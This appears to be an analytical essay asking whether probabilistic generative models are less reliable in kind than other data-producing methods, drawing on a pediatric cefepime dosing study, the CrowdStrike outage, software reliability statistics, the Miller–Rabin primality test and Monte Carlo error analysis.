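# Are Probabilistic Generative Models Less Reliable in Kind than Other Ways of Producing Data?

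## What is being compared

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces complex outputs by sampling from a distribution learned from training data. The best-known examples write text; others produce images, molecular structures or weather maps. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, gives a similar definition and emphasizes the word "complex", which means that the output has many parts that must fit together, whereas a classifier returns a single label. The learned distribution assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Training encodes it in the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside the network.

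Probabilistic generative models make mistakes, and two runs on the same input can give different answers. Together, these facts may seem to imply that a system that samples cannot be reliable in the way that a calculator or a laboratory instrument is. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) calls non-deterministic output "fundamentally misaligned" with clinical situations in which users need reproducible guidance. The paper is about drug dosing, which is a good place to start because a doctor can put much the same request to several quite different kinds of system.

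### One request, five ways to answer it

One test case is an 11-year-old boy who weighs 35 kg and has acute kidney injury. He passes no urine, so a machine filters his blood continuously (continuous kidney replacement therapy). His doctors want to give him the antibiotic cefepime. Between doses, the concentration of unbound drug should always stay above 8 mg/L, the lowest level that stops the suspected bacterium from growing, and preferably above four times that level. The treatment may fail if he gets too little cefepime, and too much can poison his nervous system.

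The doctors could look the drug up in a reference database, where editors write entries from the published literature. The answer is wrong if the editors misread that literature, if newer findings have superseded it, or if no entry fits a child on this machine. References also disagree with one another. *Drug-Induced Nephrotoxicity and Dose Adjustment Recommendations* (2015) compared four and found a kappa of 0.346 for dose adjustment, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For uses outside a drug's licence, *Off-label use information in electronic drug information resources* (2022) put the consistency of dose information at 82% for the best of five references and 37% for the worst.

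A rule-based program computes the dose from a formula that people chose. Hambrick, Punt and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo simulations of cefepime in children receiving continuous kidney replacement therapy*, started from such a formula for clearance, the volume of plasma the body clears of the drug each hour. In their formula, clearance scales with weight to the power 0.75 and with serum creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, to the power −0.392. A creatinine value half of what it should be therefore always raises the computed clearance by about 31%. The case report *ESBL-Producing Klebsiella pneumoniae Bacteraemia with Renal Micro-Abscesses Treated with Cefepime–Enmetazobactam* (2026) lists critical illness and low muscle mass among the conditions in which creatinine-based estimates may mislead. The rule itself can also be faulty. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical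 decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, traced missing and spurious hospital alerts to wrong entries in the programs' lists.

A randomised simulation replaces the single average child with many invented ones. For each of six dosing regimens, Hambrick and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 virtual patients, whose clearance and volume of distribution (the apparent volume through which the drug spreads) varied around the formula's values by 31.8% and 22.2% respectively. They counted how many patients stayed above the target. With standard filtration and almost no kidney function, only a continuous infusion of 150 mg/kg a day kept more than 90% of them above the fourfold level. For the boy that would be 5,250 mg a day, though his filtration rate is somewhat lower than the simulated one. The result depends on the equations and the assumed variation, so simulating more patients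 cannot correct an error in either. For example, the simulation assumed that the share of drug passing the filter was 0.8, and published values range from 0.64 to 0.83.

A measuring instrument cannot propose a first dose, but it can measure the concentration a dose has produced, which doctors use to adjust later doses. *Development and validation of a cefepime population pharmacokinetic model to guide treatment* (2026) describes a mass-spectrometry assay for cefepime whose average readings were between 97.9% and 102.8% of the true value, with a spread of at most 1.7% between repeated measurements. The reading comes from a physical interaction with the sample plus a calibration, and it goes wrong when the calibration drifts or the sample lies outside the calibrated range. An accurate reading can also go out of date. In the cefepime case report, the patient's first level was 67.37 mg/L and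 later ones were between 15.75 and 30.39 mg/L.

Finally, the doctors can type the case into a chatbot. For Hambrick and colleagues' 2026 study, six investigators entered this case and two others, word for word, into six freely available systems between July and September 2025. Mean agreement with the investigators' literature-based consensus was 63%. Google Gemini scored 27.9%, and OpenEvidence, which its makers trained on medical literature, scored 94.3%. When one investigator per system repeated the prompts three times in fresh browser sessions, the recommended daily dose varied by an average of 50% for OpenEvidence and 469% for ChatGPT, measured against the lowest dose given. Three cases and mostly free models from mid-2025 are weak evidence for any general failure rate, but they show what an error looks like. For a 10 kg toddler who needed a different antibiotic, one of Claude's answers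 used sound equations partway, then recommended 320–400 mg a day, less than half the consensus dose. It also stated an hourly rate per kilogram that was ten times too high. The text was drawn from a learned distribution, and such an answer is wrong when the distribution gives weight to a dose that reads well but does not suit the patient, or when the draw lands on an unlikely and bad continuation.

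### From training to an answer

A probabilistic generative model produces data in three steps. First, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the model assigns high probability to the examples in its data, and the parameters then stay fixed. Next, the user's input x conditions the model's distribution, giving the probability of each possible output y given that input, written p(y | x). Finally, a sampling rule picks one output.

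Language models pick it piece by piece. Each piece, or token, is a word or a fragment of one, and the model is autoregressive, meaning that every token it produces becomes part of the input for the next:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the request and the tokens before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that after the words "cefepime 50 mg/kg every" the model gives "8" a probability of 0.6, "12" a probability of 0.3 and "6" a probability of 0.1. Plain sampling then produces an eight-hour interval in about six runs out of ten and a twelve-hour interval in about three, and the justification that follows will tend to fit whichever interval was sampled. The temperature setting controls how random each choice is. At zero, the model always outputs the most probable token, here "8", although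 numerical effects in the hardware can still make two runs differ.

Small uncertainties at each step compound over a long text. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 200 steps, only about 13% of runs (0.99 to the power 200) will pick it every time. Many of the other runs may differ only in phrasing and recommend the same dose, so the number of differing texts is a poor guide to how often the advice differs.

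Diffusion models, which are common in image and scientific work, build the whole output together. During training, developers add varying amounts of random noise to examples, and the network learns to remove it. To generate an output, the network starts from noise and removes a little at each stage. Rathkopf contrasts generative models, which aim at the full distribution of the data, P(X), with classifiers, which learn the probability of a label given an input, P(Y | X). The contrast is less clean for chatbots, since the formula above is also a conditional distribution. Chatbots differ from classifiers in the size and structure of y.

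### Four properties that come apart

A system is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. The Dictionary of Algorithms and Data Structures describes a *deterministic algorithm* as one whose behaviour can be completely predicted from the input. It adds that a program that uses random numbers may still be deterministic if they come from a pseudo-random generator. Such a generator is a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a random-looking sequence, so a simulation with a fixed seed can repeat itself exactly.

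Predictability, for a user, is the ability to foresee what an output will be like, or whether it will fail, before relying on it. A deterministic method can still be unpredictable in this sense. In *Development and Evaluation of a Vancomycin Pharmacokinetic Model Selection Algorithm*, Hughes, Faldasz and colleagues (2026), who work for a maker of dosing software, report that they left one published model out of their tool because small changes in patient data or sample timing caused large shifts in its estimates. They cite practical experience and give no figures. Such a model normally returns the same estimate for the same data, but a clinician would still struggle to guess how a slightly later blood sample would change that estimate.

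An output is correct if it is acceptable for its input, and a system can be perfectly predictable without being correct. *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose* (Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues, 2015) describes calculators that treated a missing blood glucose reading as zero. The usual correction to a dose is the current glucose minus the target, divided by a personal sensitivity factor. With a target of 6 mmol/L and a factor of 2, a skipped reading would take 3 units off the dose, and anyone who knows of the flaw can work out the error in advance.

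Reliability is a property of a system over time, while correctness applies to a single output. Gemini's free version gave some answers that matched the literature, but 27.9% agreement is too low to call it reliable for this task. NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definition of reliability in the AI Risk Management Framework from an international standard, as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. BIS, the Bureau of Indian Standards, quotes another international standard that defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results". On a strict reading of the BIS wording, variation makes a system less reliable even when every variant is acceptable. Under the NIST definition, variation matters only if some variants fail, so the cefepime assay is reliable but not deterministic, since its repeated readings vary by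 about a percent. This report uses the NIST definition from here on.

Setting the temperature to zero therefore only makes a model's output repeatable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a position paper against deterministic inference, argues that deterministic testing underestimates risk because it masks rare harmful outputs. This objection is fair if the operator will later run the model with sampling. If the operator also keeps the temperature at zero in use, the masked outputs should rarely occur on the tested prompt, though a slight rewording could still produce one.

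### What a claim of reliability needs

A failure is an output that does not do what the user's purpose requires, whether or not it repeats. The failure rate is the probability of failure on an input drawn from the conditions of actual use. Because it is an average, very different systems can have the same rate. For example, two dosing programs could each fail 5% of the time, one by giving the wrong dose for the same 5% of patients on every attempt and the other by having a 5% chance of error with every patient. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) that fail predictably on specific tasks from those that fail randomly at the same rate. Repeating a query will often expose an intermittent error but never a fixed one.

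Counting failures requires a specification, a statement made independently of the system of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The target concentration is a partial specification for this boy's cefepime, but experts accept a range of regimens that might reach it. Hambrick and colleagues therefore scored the chatbots' doses against two standards, and the scores depended heavily on which was used. Claude's answers agreed with the literature consensus in 69.3% of cases and with Lexicomp, a drug reference common in hospitals, in 27.7%.

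Refusals raise the same difficulty. Claude sometimes declined to recommend a dose, and the investigators scored a missing answer as disagreement. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or refers the case to a person. The right way to score a refusal depends on what the doctor needed at that moment, and a specification has to settle beforehand how refusals count.

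Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is reliable enough for a stated use. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and documented evidence. They describe a "reliability case", a written argument that combines these and expires when the model, its source documents or its tools change. The five dosing methods differ greatly in their assurance. Laboratories that measure antibiotic levels can join an external programme. *Development and validation of an UPLC–MS/MS assay for the simultaneous quantification* describes a twice-yearly Dutch one that accepts results within 20% of the true concentration. The 2024 simulation used limits for bias (20%) and imprecision (35%) that were set in advance, and its filtration model was checked against real blood samples, though from only four patients.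 Among the chatbots, Microsoft Copilot and OpenEvidence did not disclose which software version was answering, so it is hard to tell which system any evidence about them would apply to.

### Three candidate differences, two questions

Three features might set generative models apart. Their outputs vary from run to run. They follow a rule learned from data rather than one that people specified. And their output is open-ended, with many acceptable answers and no complete list of them.

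Each of these can occur without the others. *Nephrocast-V*, a learned model, predicts a patient's level of the antibiotic vancomycin two days ahead as a single number. Such a trained predictor ordinarily gives the same output for the same record, as does a classifier that always reports its most probable label. The cefepime simulation, however, is a hand-written program that draws at random. The line between learned and specified rules is not sharp either, because people chose the form of the clearance equation but fitted its constants to patient data.

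| System | Same output on repetition? | Source of the rule | Form of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | Yes, until editors revise the entry | Editors' reading of the literature | Stored entry |
| Rule-based program | Ordinarily yes | Written formula, often with fitted constants | One dose |
| Randomised simulation | Only with a fixed seed | Written equations and assumed scatter | Share of virtual patients on target |
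| Measuring instrument | No, but within a known spread | Physical process and calibration | One concentration |
| Learned predictor | Ordinarily yes | Learned from patient records | One number |
| Generative model | Often no | Learned from very large collections of examples | Regimen, reasons, citations |

Generative models would differ in kind from other ways of producing data if the methods that establish reliability elsewhere did not carry over to them. A higher failure rate that familiar methods can measure would be a difference of degree. Whether generative models warrant stricter requirements is a separate question. A difference in kind might call for nothing extra if checks around the model catch its errors before anyone acts on them. Strict requirements can also be justified by the severity of an error alone. This is the basis for the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic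 error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, and an authority could set the same target for a lookup table if enough lives depended on it.

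## How deterministic software fails

An ordinary program makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input, but its users cannot predict when the next mistake will come, because that depends on which inputs the program receives. The faulty program behind the computer outage of 19 July 2024 had run for months before it received an input that triggered the fault.

CrowdStrike, a security company, makes the Falcon sensor, a program that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. Between new versions of the sensor, the company sends out small files of rules that describe suspicious activity. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July 2024 outage to a version of the sensor from February. That version introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The first rules of this type had a wildcard,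 which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. On 19 July the company sent out two more rules, and one of them had a specific criterion in the 21st field. To check it, the sensor read memory beyond the end of the list of 20 values and crashed. The sensor runs inside the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed too.

Several checks had missed the mismatch. CrowdStrike's automated tests consisted of 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in field 21. A separate program checked the new rules before release, but it used a definition that listed 21 inputs, so the rules passed. The first rules, released on 5 March, and three more updates in April had also caused no trouble, according to CrowdStrike's timeline, which the consulting firm Kepner-Tregoe reproduces.

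### Where the probability comes from

A fault is a defect in a program, and it can exist long before it causes a failure. CrowdStrike's sensor had contained the fault since February when the failures occurred in July.

Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, describe a program by a function that assigns every possible input either a success or a failure. For a deterministic program these assignments never change. The uncertainty lies in which inputs arrive. Let F be the set of inputs on which the program fails, and let P(x) be the probability that the next input from actual use is x. The failure rate is then

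θ = Σ P(x), summed over every x in F

The code determines F, but P(x) depends on the people and machines that use the program, so the same bug can cause failures at very different rates. For example, the insulin calculators in the previous section treated a missing glucose reading as zero. Suppose two people use the same calculator before each of three daily meals. One has a meter that normally fills in the reading, and the other types it by hand and sometimes forgets. The probabilities below are invented, and each is a share of all that person's calculations.

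| Failing input | Automatic meter | Typed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| No reading at breakfast | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| No reading at lunch | 0.0005 | 0.03 |
| No reading at dinner | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Failure rate (sum) | 0.002 | 0.06 |

The first person gets a wrong dose about once every five and a half months, and the second gets one every five or six days. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, insist that a program's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment. They add that engineers cannot predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. If the developers knew which inputs were in F, they could recalculate the sum for any new group of users, but they would presumably fix the bug instead.

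The formula changes slightly for systems whose answers vary between runs. Each input x has a probability of failure, f(x), from 0 to 1, and the failure rate is Σ P(x) f(x) over all inputs. A deterministic program is the special case in which every f(x) is either 0 or 1.

Until 19 July, no CrowdStrike rule had a specific criterion in field 21, so the fault added nothing to the sensor's failure rate. The company itself then changed the inputs by releasing a new file with such a rule, which affected every computer that received it.

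### The dispute over failure rates

Some safety engineers reject failure rates for software altogether. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) revived the argument on a mailing list that year. Ladkin and Littlewood wanted to replace an annex of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, because they found the annex's statistical advice sparse and sometimes misleading.

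Hardware fails because parts corrode, weaken with use or are badly made, and engineers know from long records how often this happens. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that software has no such mechanisms and that it is a mistake to give it a failure rate as if it were another hardware component. Littlewood had already answered this objection in a post that Jensen (2015) quotes in full in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*. Littlewood grants that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when they recur, and that its mechanism of failure differs from hardware's. But nobody knows when the program will next receive an input that makes it fail, and a failure rate expresses that uncertainty. Ladkin and colleagues compare this to throwing a die. The speed, spin and height of the throw determine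 the result, but a gambler who cannot measure them is right to base bets on a one-in-six chance for each number.

I think this settles the narrow question of whether a deterministic program can have a failure rate.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers who doubt that anyone can measure very low failure rates, start from the same model in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They treat a program as either correct or incorrect and attribute the randomness to its surroundings.

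Daniels and Tudor have a better objection. The usual statistics treat software as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same probability of failure each time, but most programs keep some state from one run to the next. Their example is a program that adds one to a counter on every run and gives a wrong output when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. It would work 65,535 times in a row and then fail with certainty.

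Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that they never defined a trial. A tester who wants independent trials has to start each one from the same known state, usually by resetting all memory. His example is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a warning signal stays high for a set time, and then resets itself completely. The reply is correct, but it makes testing slower for programs that run for long periods without a reset, because each trial has to be longer. If a system restarts once a month, a single trial takes a month. For aircraft software, Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, count a whole mission as one trial.

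A program's surroundings can also change. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure, which they say would give its users a high degree of confidence, and then fails on 29 February 2020. Ladkin answers that the date is one of the program's inputs, and that no statistical model gives confidence about an input the program has never received. The failure-free run also justifies less confidence than Daniels and Tudor suggest. By the formula derived below, it supports a claim of at most one failure in about 11,700 hours, or 16 months, and one failure every four years is well within that limit. However, every copy would fail on the same day, so a low average failure rate would not help anyone who depended on the program on 29 February.

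Jensen's objection comes from military systems, where failures are interdependent and chaotic. Jensen thinks other formalisms describe uncertainty in these systems better than probability does, and lists books on those formalisms but works through no example. The objection has force when an opponent chooses the inputs, because an attacker who knows one failing input can submit it every time, raising its probability to 1. A failure rate from ordinary use is therefore poor evidence of security.

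Another member of the list, Derek Jones, complained that theory with little data behind it is speculation. Ladkin (2015) compared the mathematics to arithmetic, which nobody tests by experiment. This is a defense of the formulas, but only evidence about a particular program can show that the program meets their assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini do cite industrial experience in which later use confirmed predictions made from testing.

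The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple safety interlock that keeps no memory between runs, which is much like Ladkin's reactor device. Ladkin agrees with them that engineers cannot look up a number in the standard's table and apply it to their software. Littlewood also writes that the models do not fit every system. The two sides still disagree about how many real programs meet the models' conditions.

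### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose that a program has failure rate p, and that testers draw n inputs independently from the conditions of actual use. The program passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the testers choose n so that a program with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of passing every test:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

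n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. To show that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need 29,956 tests without a failure, or about 30,000. For a program that runs continuously with a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the same reasoning gives t ≈ 3/λ. Showing that it fails less than once per billion hours therefore takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for a single copy. The table from IEC 61508 that Daniels and Tudor reproduce contains the same two figures.

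This is weaker than a 95% probability that the program is good enough. The calculation gives the chance that a bad program would pass the tests, but it does not account for how likely the program was to be bad before testing. Bertolino and Strigini criticise this kind of confidence level for that reason. Daniels and Tudor add that developers who change the program during the tests must start again unless they can justify keeping the earlier results.

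The derivation also applies to a system whose answers to the same input vary, because such a system passes each independently drawn test with probability 1 − p.

The tests must also be representative, as CrowdStrike's case shows. Suppose that a million computers (an invented number) had run the sensor continuously from 5 March to 19 July. They would have accumulated almost 3.3 billion hours without a crash from this fault, enough on paper to support a claim of less than one crash per billion hours. But every rule they had received had a wildcard in field 21, so none of those hours tested the next rule, which had no wildcard there.

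### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software against a reliability target of the kind used in aviation, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this target would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

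Developers normally repair a program when it fails, and reliability growth models use the times between failures to predict how reliable the repaired version will be. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. If they tested ten inputs a second, they would need about 340,000 years to find the last bug.

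Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data they cite on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

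They also asked what an observer with no other information should conclude from a period of perfect working. After t₀ hours without failure, their answer for the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To establish an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, an observer must first watch it run for a billion. These figures depend on how one represents ignorance mathematically, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that no reasonable alternative would close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

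Engineers have tried to avoid this problem by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions, tested on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. Testers would again need impossibly long tests to show that joint failures are rare enough.

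The difficulty is much smaller for systems that act rarely. Bertolino and Strigini consider a reactor protection system that faces two emergencies a year for 30 years. A failure rate of one in 1,000 gives it a 94% chance of handling all 60, and about 3,000 tests can support that rate. Regulators can also limit how much a plant relies on one program. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear guidelines that don't let anyone assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection must get it from separate safety mechanisms.

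### What design evidence and proof add

Confidence in a program can also come from how it was built. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. With no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, they put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, so the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good measure of similarity between programs.

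Bertolino and Strigini propose estimating the probability that a program has no dangerous fault. A program without such a fault will never fail dangerously, however long it is used, so the chance of a lifetime without dangerous failure is at least as high as this probability. In one of their examples, 400 airliners carrying a critical system make a total of 3.6 million flights. For a 90% chance that the system never fails, its failure rate must be below about three in 100 million flights. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate takes roughly 100 million failure-free test flights. A justified 90% probability of perfection would give the same assurance. Bertolino and Strigini think such a figure is plausible for a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a narrow claim backed by proof. Justifying it would require records of how often similar programs turned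 out to be free of faults, and in 1998 they reported that nobody was collecting them.

Unlike testing, a formal proof can show that code meets a written specification for every input, including inputs that no tester would think of. Daniels and Tudor describe a 2018 trial on six automotive functions into which the organisers had inserted 48 errors. Human reviewers, a commercial tool and a tool based on formal methods each found all 48, but the formal tool was 60–80% faster and found a 49th that nobody had planted. Tudor's company makes the formal tool. The trial is better evidence that the tool is faster than that it detects more errors.

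A proof that software meets its specification cannot show that the specification is right. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw partly because its software, as its requirements specified, delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing-gear legs registered weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software that followed its requirements pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor use these cases to argue that requirements are now the weak point. They report that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed under the aviation standard DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. This record is impressive for standards that prescribe development methods and set no software failure rate. But it excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements, such as the 737 MAX crashes,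 and it took years of flying to establish.

A proof that CrowdStrike's new rules matched their definition would have succeeded, even though the definition was wrong about the code. Trying to prove that the sensor never reads beyond the end of a list would have exposed the fault. After the outage, the company made the program check for such reads as it runs, and added tests that put a specific criterion in every field. It also began releasing new rules to a small group of computers first and widening the release only if those computers keep working. If it had done this in July, the fault would have crashed the first group, and the company could have withdrawn the file before it reached the rest.

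## Random methods whose error is known

Some programs that draw random numbers have stronger guarantees than almost any deterministic program. The best-known example tests whether a large number is prime, that is, divisible only by 1 and itself. Encryption software needs primes with hundreds of digits, and testing such numbers by trying possible divisors would take far too long. Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, took a condition that Gary Miller had used in a deterministic test and applied it to numbers chosen at random. The resulting Miller–Rabin test is among the most widely used primality tests, according to Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues (2018) in *Prime and Prejudice*.

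### The Miller–Rabin test

The user supplies the number n. In each round, the program picks a base b at random from 1 to n − 1. If n is prime, bⁿ⁻¹ always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Any other remainder proves that n is composite, a product of smaller numbers.

Used alone, this check is the Fermat test, and some composite numbers nearly always pass it. One is 652,969,351 (271 × 811 × 2,971). It passes for the roughly 99.5% of bases that share no factor with it, so it has a 90% chance of passing 20 rounds.

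The Miller–Rabin test also checks how the power reaches 1. The program writes n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd, computes the remainder of bᵈ when divided by n, and squares it s times to reach the remainder of bⁿ⁻¹. If n is prime, the only remainders that give 1 when squared are 1 and n − 1, which behaves like −1. The sequence must therefore start at 1 or include n − 1 before the last squaring. If it does neither, n is composite, and Rabin calls b a witness.

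For n = 91, which is 7 × 13, n − 1 is 2 × 45, so 91 passes if b⁴⁵ leaves a remainder of 1 or 90 when divided by 91. With b = 3 the remainder is 27, which proves that 91 is composite. With b = 10 it is 90, and 91 passes. We can count the bases for which it passes by looking at the remainders when b⁴⁵ is divided by 7 and by 13. For the 72 bases that share no factor with 91, the remainder is 1 or −1 for 7, and 1, 5, 8 or −1 for 13. Each of the eight combinations occurs for nine bases. The number passes only if both remainders are 1 or both are −1, which happens for 18 of the 72 bases, exactly a quarter. The remaining 18 of the 90 possible bases are multiples of 7 or 13, and 91 always fails with them, so the chance of passing one round is 18 in 90, or 20%.

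Half of the 72 bases failed because their remainder for the factor 13 was neither 1 nor −1, and half of the rest failed because the signs disagreed. Rabin proved that something similar happens for every composite number above 4, so none has more than a 1/4 chance of passing a round. Numbers like 652,969,351 avoid the failures caused by remainders other than 1 and −1, but they have at least three different prime factors, and three signs agree in at most two of eight cases. This number passes for 24.9% of bases, which is close to the limit.

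A shorter proof gives a weaker limit of 1/2. *The Miller-Rabin Primality Test* (Selinger, 2014) shows that the bases that let a composite number pass all lie in a subgroup, a set in which the product of any two members is also a member. A subgroup's size divides the size of the whole group, so a subgroup that leaves anything out contains at most half of the group. A limit of 1/2 would still be useful, since 40 rounds would give the same guarantee as 20 rounds with a limit of 1/4.

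The program draws a new base for each round, independently of the others. A composite number therefore passes 20 rounds with probability at most

(1/4)²⁰ ≈ 9.1 × 10⁻¹³

or about 9 in 10 trillion. A prime always passes, so the program can make a mistake only when it answers "prime".

This limit holds for each composite number separately. In the failure-rate formula Σ P(x) f(x), the chance of failure f(x) is therefore at most 9 in 10 trillion for every input x. The sum has the same limit whoever chooses the inputs, so nobody needs to study the conditions of use first.

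### What the bound does not cover

The probability that a number that passed is composite depends partly on how many of the tested numbers were prime to begin with, as *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime* (Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues, 1988) points out. People easily mistake the bound for this probability. Suppose a program picks random odd numbers of about 250 binary digits, of which roughly one in 87 is prime, and every composite passes a round with probability exactly 1/4. For each prime there are 86 composites, and 21 or 22 of them pass the first round, so about 96% of the numbers that pass it are composite. After 20 rounds the share falls to about 8 in 100 billion, which is still 86 times the bound. If somebody submits only composite numbers, every number that passes is composite, however many rounds the program runs.

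The actual error rates for random numbers are much lower, because most composites pass far less often than the limit allows. Beauchemin and colleagues give the example of 42,799, which passes for only about 2% of bases.

Programmers who rely on this average lose the guarantee that holds for every input. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, ran fewer rounds on larger numbers because a large composite chosen at random hardly ever passes. Its documented error was below 2⁻⁸⁰, less than one in a trillion trillion. Albrecht and colleagues constructed composite numbers of 2,048 binary digits that passed with probability 1/16, the worst-case limit for two rounds. An attacker who gets a composite number accepted as prime may be able to read encrypted messages.

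Other libraries had removed the randomness. GNU GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, started its random-number generator from the same state each time, so the bases depended only on n. Albrecht and colleagues built a composite number that passed 15 rounds, GMP's recommended minimum, on every attempt. Fixed bases are safe below a known limit. For example, 2, 5, 7 and 13 give the right answer for every number up to 25 billion. But with 2, 3, 5 and 7, the test always wrongly reports that 3,215,031,751 is prime. Random bases are more reliable here than repeatable ones because an attacker cannot prepare a number for bases the program has not yet drawn.

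Rabin calculated that 30 rounds bring the probability of error below one in a billion billion, which he thought was small compared with the rate of machine errors. The GMP case supports him, because the theorem was correct but the program did not meet its assumptions.

### Sampling error and model error

Monte Carlo simulation uses random draws to estimate a quantity, as the cefepime simulation did when it counted virtual patients who stayed above the target concentration. Suppose that a simulated event happens in a proportion p of runs in the long term. Each run scores 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and these scores have a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from p, is the square root of the result:

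standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 0.001. About 95% of such simulations will give an estimate within two standard errors of p, so between 0.8% and 1.2%. Analysts don't know p beforehand, but p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, so an estimate from 10,000 independent runs has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, whatever the event or model.

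Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. Rare events need more runs than common ones for the same relative precision. An analyst needs about 100 million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million probability with a standard error of 10% of its value.

The formula measures the distance between the estimate and the answer the model would give after infinitely many runs. The model itself may be wrong, and the two errors add up:

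estimate − truth = (estimate − p) + (p − truth)

Suppose p is 1% in the model but the event happens in 2% of real cases. The last column below shows the combined error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.

| Runs | Standard error (percentage points) | Model error (percentage points) | Typical total error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.005 |
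| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.00005 |

Increasing the number of runs from 10,000 to a million gains almost nothing and can even mislead. The analyst would now report a range of 0.98% to 1.02%, and a reader might think the answer is right because the range is narrow.

When a regimen keeps 90% of 1,000 virtual patients above the target, that estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is precise enough to choose between most regimens. But if the lowest published figure for the share of drug passing through the filter is right for the boy's machine, the filter clears the drug a fifth more slowly than it does in every virtual patient. This error could be found only by taking measurements from real patients.

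### Chosen and learned distributions

In classical statistics, a person chooses the distribution that generates the data. A hospital planner might simulate arrivals at an emergency department as a Poisson process with an average of four patients an hour. The planner is then assuming that patients arrive one at a time, that one arrival doesn't affect the next, and that the average rate stays constant. The planner can calculate from these assumptions, without running a simulation, that ten or more patients will arrive in about 0.8% of hours.

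The planner can also check the assumptions against the hospital's records. In a Poisson process, the variance of the hourly counts equals their mean. If the records show a mean of 4 and a variance of 12, at least one assumption is false. Perhaps more people come in the evening, or road accidents bring in several at once. The planner can test each explanation and change the part of the model that was wrong.

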